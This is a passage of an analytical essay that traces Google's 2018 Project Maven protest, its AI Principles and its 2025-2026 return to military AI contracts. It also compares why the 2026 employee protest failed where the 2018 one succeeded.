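Google was already working on rules of some kind when Gizmodo broke the Maven story on 6 March. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that day that the company was continuing to "develop policies and safeguards" for machine learning. CBS News reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Google had been putting together a patchwork of such policies for years. Greene wrote in June that Google had seen the need for principles "at the start of considering the contract". Tracy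 Frey, a director at Google Cloud, gave the earliest date in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), where she wrote that the company began developing its AI Principles in mid-2017, before it signed the Maven contract.

The March statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because employees had been complaining in private since the autumn and the policies could have been a response to them. Frey's date would rule that out. But she was writing two years after the principles came out, in a post promoting Google's approach to ethics, and she cited no document from 2017. Her date may still be correct. If so, Google worked on the principles for most of a year without finishing them, then finished them within about two months of Greene's promise to staff. The protest probably explains why the work sped up.

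Executives also worried about Google's reputation. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li advised colleagues announcing the contract to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", in an email quoted in Slashdot's *Google Promises Ethical Principles To Guide Development of Military AI*. Her answer to the risk was to keep quiet about the AI rather than refuse the work, but Google could no longer keep quiet once employees had objected in public. The fear of bad publicity, sometimes given as a rival explanation for the principles, therefore looks more like the means by which the protest succeeded than a separate cause.

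Some of the support for a weapons ban may have come from senior researchers. Greene said that Google's leading AI researchers had helped to guide the principles. Bergen reported that Jeff Dean, the company's AI chief, was comfortable with selling the military something like Gmail but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. The organisers claimed some credit in their email of 1 June, telling the signers that "we worked to make this happen". They also urged the signers to make sure they were not "cut out of the process", which suggests that the organisers did not expect much say in the drafting.

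Most of the seven objectives have little to do with war. Bias, privacy and scientific standards matter to any company that sells AI to businesses and consumers, and Google might well have published something about them without Maven. Most likely, Google was already preparing general rules, and the protest made it finish them sooner and take a definite position on weapons. No draft from before the protest has become public to confirm or disprove this. There is better evidence that the protest ended the contract, because Greene reportedly gave the backlash as her reason.

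### What the signers got

Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes the letter's two demands word for word, so readers can compare what employees asked for with what they received.

| Demand | What Google granted | What Google did not grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Project Maven | No new contract after March 2019 | Cancellation: work continued for about nine months |
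| Draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology | A published policy against AI weapons and some surveillance, with internal reviews | A ban on all warfare technology, a rule for contractors, or a permanent commitment |

The employees got most of what they wanted on Maven, though late. The AI Principles were much narrower than the policy they had asked for. The principles covered only AI and included nothing about Google's contractors, even though Google had itself been a subcontractor on Maven.

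The signers had also wanted a permanent policy, but Google wrote that it was willing to adapt its approach over time. Pichai reportedly told staff he hoped the principles would stand "the test of time", according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*, but the company dropped its weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025.

### The first decisions under the new rules

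By December 2018 Google had set up three groups to review projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, social scientists and human rights specialists, made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology and its uses, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. The company said it had carried out more than 100 reviews and planned to add an external advisory group.

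Most projects passed review. Google changed some, such as its research on visual speech recognition, and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions, so the reviews could delay a product the company might have sold. None of Google's published examples involved a military customer, though, so they are weak evidence of how the reviewers would have handled another contract like Maven.

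Google Cloud had separate reviews for its products and for early-stage deals that involved custom AI. Frey wrote that reviewers developed a kind of "case law" over time, and that no checklist would be enough. She also said Google did not disclose every decision. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the reviewers treated similar contracts alike.

Google's largest military decision of 2018 was to withdraw from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon contract, on 8 October, four days before bids were due. The Verge had reported in June that Google still wanted a share of the contract, as long as the tasks were consistent with the AI Principles. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes the company's two reasons: it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract were outside its government certifications.

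The concern about the principles was reasonable. The Pentagon wanted a single company to provide the whole JEDI system, and its published objectives included helping "warfighters" make decisions at "mission-speed". The company could not know in advance everything the military would run on its servers over ten years. GeekWire had predicted in June that the principles would rule Google out if the Pentagon insisted on one supplier.

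Google's lack of certifications might have been enough to stop it anyway. Defense One had reported that the draft requirements gave the winner nine months to obtain clearance for secret and top-secret data, so a company could bid without it. But Google was well behind Amazon, and some of its engineers had refused to build the "air gap" it wanted for classified work. The staff revolt may have contributed to both of the company's reasons.

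Google also withdrew from a competition that it probably would not have won. Bergen described the company as a long shot even before the protests, because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. Google was not leaving the military market. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (pbokelly, 2018) quotes a spokesman as saying that Google would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if several companies could have shared the work. Edwards (2018) reported that Aileen Black, who had helped to win the Maven contract, said Google was "heavily pursuing" contracts that allowed more than one cloud provider. JEDI is therefore poor evidence that the principles cost Google much business, though they may have made the decision to withdraw easier.

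In a 2019 email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated that Google was not renewing its Maven image-recognition contract. He added that another technology company would take over the work and use Google Cloud for some of it. Walker described this as "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services", meaning that Google would rent out computing power but not supply the AI. He said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

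The arrangement is easy to defend under Google's principles as written, because the company had promised not to "design or deploy" certain kinds of AI and had said it would treat general-purpose tools differently from custom ones. It is much harder to reconcile with the letter in which employees argued that Google could not pass its moral responsibility to third parties.

According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. That company was probably the vendor in Walker's email, though neither Walker nor Kraus names it. Walker did not explain which Maven tasks would run on Google's servers or how much Google would earn from them. When The Intercept asked, a spokesperson only quoted the email.

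## What the protest changed, judged by events up to 2026

The Pentagon lost one supplier when Google left Maven. The military kept using Google's detection algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought the firm that maintained them. That firm was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle image-recognition start-up that Apple acquired that January. Maven had other suppliers by then, and it has since grown far beyond the programme that Google's staff argued about.

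### Maven after Google

Kraus, drawing on Katrina Manson's book, writes that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018 and that Microsoft and Amazon "were happy to take" Google's place. That year Drew Cukor began working with several organisations on a display for Maven's detections, much like the map he had wanted from Google. One was Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Pentagon business seemed to be winding down. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, now the programme's main product.

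The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to send the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, 267 of them on the busiest day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an operator can now select an object the AI has detected, compare the weapons available to hit it and order the strike, all on one screen.

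The signers of the 2018 letter had warned that the military could easily put Google's work to such uses. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during the early support for Ukraine, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. People still approve the targets, though one officer described his part as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The employees were right about how the programme would develop, even if Google's detector was only an early part of it.

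The Pentagon awarded a $480 million Maven contract in May 2024 and raised its ceiling to $1.3 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Some reports give $13 billion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but this assumes that the number still doubles every six months, as Palantir has claimed.

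In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered the Pentagon to make Palantir's Maven system a "programme of record", which gives it a settled place in the budget. Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* says it is already the military's primary AI operating system. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for it and a companion system. By September every American combatant command was using it, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

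Maven's largest known use was in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that officials said it helped plan and coordinate 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

The protest did not stop Maven, but it may have slowed it. Analysts were due to test Google's product about two years before the Army began testing Palantir's platform for targeting. But the early detectors were unreliable and many of their intended users were reluctant to use them, which could explain much of that gap.

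### Did the withdrawal cost lives?

General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in March 2019 that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. Critics of the withdrawal often contrasted that work with Google's decision to turn down work for its own country's armed forces. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show whether the withdrawal harmed Maven.

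A member of the Maven team made a much more serious accusation. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone crew working without Maven's help killed ten civilians in a strike. In a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes, the team member wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

For that to be true, Google's exit must have delayed Maven long enough to keep a working detector off that drone. The detector must also have been able to show the crew something they had missed in time to call off the strike. There is little public evidence for any of this. Tom's Hardware reports that the Maven platform was in use during the Kabul airlift, so the military had at least some of the technology in the right place and did not apply it to this strike. The Americans had also mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State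 bomber. Software that identified his car would not have corrected that mistake, though a detector that picked out children near the car might have saved them.

Investigators could test the claim by running Maven's August 2021 software on the recorded video to see what it marked. They would also need records showing why that drone lacked the software and whether Google's exit contributed.

A Google engineer who had opposed the contract gave Manson a broader reply: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this objection is easy to dispute if taken literally, since AI can spot civilians whom a person would miss. He accepts that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because better detection might make each strike safer while faster targeting might lead commanders to order many more strikes.

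Showing that Maven saves lives or causes more deaths requires data on civilian deaths per strike, with and without the software, for similar targets, and on the change in the number of strikes. The Pentagon has published neither. Single disasters are a poor substitute for these data. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish that Maven chose the school, or that analysts working without it would have avoided the mistake.

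### Google's return to military work

In December 2022 Google won part of the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the kind of shared cloud contract it had wanted in place of JEDI. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that ran on Gemini, Google's main AI model. It also reports that in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified networks.

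On 4 February 2025, Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI Principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, summarises further reasons given by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind and a co-author of the announcement. He said that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies' advanced models were now widely available, and that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself.

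These reasons support working with the military, which the 2018 principles already allowed, more than they support dropping every specific limit on that work. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon deal, makes this point in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), arguing that even someone who thinks democracies need autonomous weapons can want Google to choose which uses it will support. Hassabis has told staff that the principles "haven't changed", but by Turner's account the company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, a test that the 2018 ban on weapons did not depend on.

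Google signed its agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to Google's models through an API. The terms became public through a report in The Information that relied on one unnamed source, summarised in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Pentagon may reportedly use the AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

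The contract also states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), legal experts said that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Requiring uses to be "lawful" doesn't limit surveillance much either because, according to the experts, American agencies may buy personal data from brokers and have AI assemble it into detailed profiles. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, though he noted that OpenAI had published only part of that contract.

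Google told Reuters that offering its commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Kent Walker's 2019 email took a similar position, distinguishing general computing services from custom AI, but general-purpose AI can now do much of what once required a custom product. The Pentagon also runs the models on networks cut off from the internet, where Google cannot see what the models are doing. In 2018, some Google engineers refused to build that kind of separation. CSIS says it is unclear whether Gemini will be available inside the Maven Smart System, so Google could supply Maven again.

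Google apparently kept some of its old caution about building weapons controls to order, even after deleting its published rule. On 11 February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

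Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report in which people familiar with the negotiations said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven after the 2018 protest. Others in the administration worried that Google "could bow out again". This is the clearest sign that the protest had a lasting effect on the Pentagon, and the effect may have worked against the protesters. Google's reputation for leaving gave it a reason to accept terms that made leaving again look unlikely, though nobody has shown that Google reasoned this way.

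### The 2026 letter and the resignations

Sundar Pichai received the new letter on the day Google signed. First-day counts of signatories ranged from 560 to just over 600, and AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the letter. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan in early May that the total had reached about 1,000. DeepMind staff had organised the letter and made up two-fifths of the original signatories.

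They asked Google to refuse all classified work because otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This demand was clearer than the 2018 ban on "warfare technology", because everyone can tell whether a network is classified. It was also so broad that it would have ruled out harmless classified work. One organiser told the Financial Times that the group took "a lot of inspiration" from the Maven protest.

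Google did not announce the agreement to its staff. Turner learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight. In a later memo, managers said the company "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, said employees who raised concerns were encouraged to trust their leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

In May, DeepMind workers in Britain voted to unionise. Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) describes the vote as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. In June, a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Turner published his account of his resignation in July. Liguori resigned in October.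 She told Biddle that she also objected to Google's work for Israel (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 he had backed the AI company Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. But Turner, who had urged him to use his influence against the deal, says no public information connects his departure to it. The deal stayed in place. In May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies supplying AI for "lawful operational use".

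### Why the second protest failed

Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in early 2018. The table's 2026 percentages are based on that figure, so they are approximate.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 by mid-May, nearly 5,000 in the end | About 600 on 27 April, about 1,000 by early May |
| Share of Alphabet staff | 4.7 to 5.9 per cent | 0.3 to 0.5 per cent |
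| At stake for Google | A $15 million subcontract and better prospects for cloud contracts | A Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and relations with the government |
| Rivals | Competed for the work and took it over | OpenAI and xAI had signed; Anthropic had refused and the Pentagon had penalised it |
| Job market | Employees warned that Maven would hurt recruitment | Layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry |
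| Ways to organise | Mailing lists, an internal social network, staff debates | Many lists and the social network closed; some team channels and private chats |
| Google's answer | No renewal, and the AI Principles | Signed the deal and defended it |

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had learned from 2018 to "crack down on internal communication", closing many mailing lists and the internal social network. Her second point fits the numbers well, because the 2018 objectors had used that network to tell colleagues about Maven, whereas in 2026 the DeepMind researcher said some staff had never heard of the letter.

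But staff could still organise. Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and other research staff in a day or two for an earlier petition to Dean. The closures probably did more to stop the protest from spreading across Google than to hinder it inside DeepMind.

Layoffs are a less convincing explanation for DeepMind, because rival laboratories compete for its best researchers. Turner thought Google could ignore 100 ordinary resignations but not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. No one that hard to replace is known to have threatened to leave over the deal. Still, about a third of the signatories withheld their names, and The Next Web reports that they feared retaliation.

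Google could also point out that its rivals had signed, but this is at most part of the explanation, because rivals were willing to do the work in 2018 too. After OpenAI's staff objected to its deal and customers boycotted the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI faced the same government and much the same job market as Google, so neither of these made concessions impossible.

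Government pressure was new. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them too. Google had far more government business to lose than it had at the time of Maven. This could well explain why it accepted such weak terms, but it can't explain Google's return to defence work, which began years earlier. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court and still appeared on the Pentagon's list in May. Companies could therefore resist a little without losing their contracts, though filing a brief is much safer than refusing the terms.

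Google's leaders may have become more willing to do military work, as Hassabis's explanation suggests. But Sergey Brin was already defending such work to employees in May 2018, a few days before Google gave up Maven. The amount of opposition the leaders expected may have changed instead, or what they stood to lose by giving way. Employees' views may also have changed, but the signatures cannot show this, because people who had never heard of the letter could not sign it.

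Nearly all the conditions that might have affected the outcome changed between 2018 and 2026, and most of the changes made a successful protest less likely. Abandoning Maven also cost Google little money, so the 2018 protest might have failed against a larger contract, even with the mailing lists and strong job market employees had then. With only two cases, any of these explanations can fit both outcomes. OpenAI is a useful third case, but its customers were protesting along with its staff. Records of what Pichai and his advisers discussed before each decision would be better evidence, but Google has released none.
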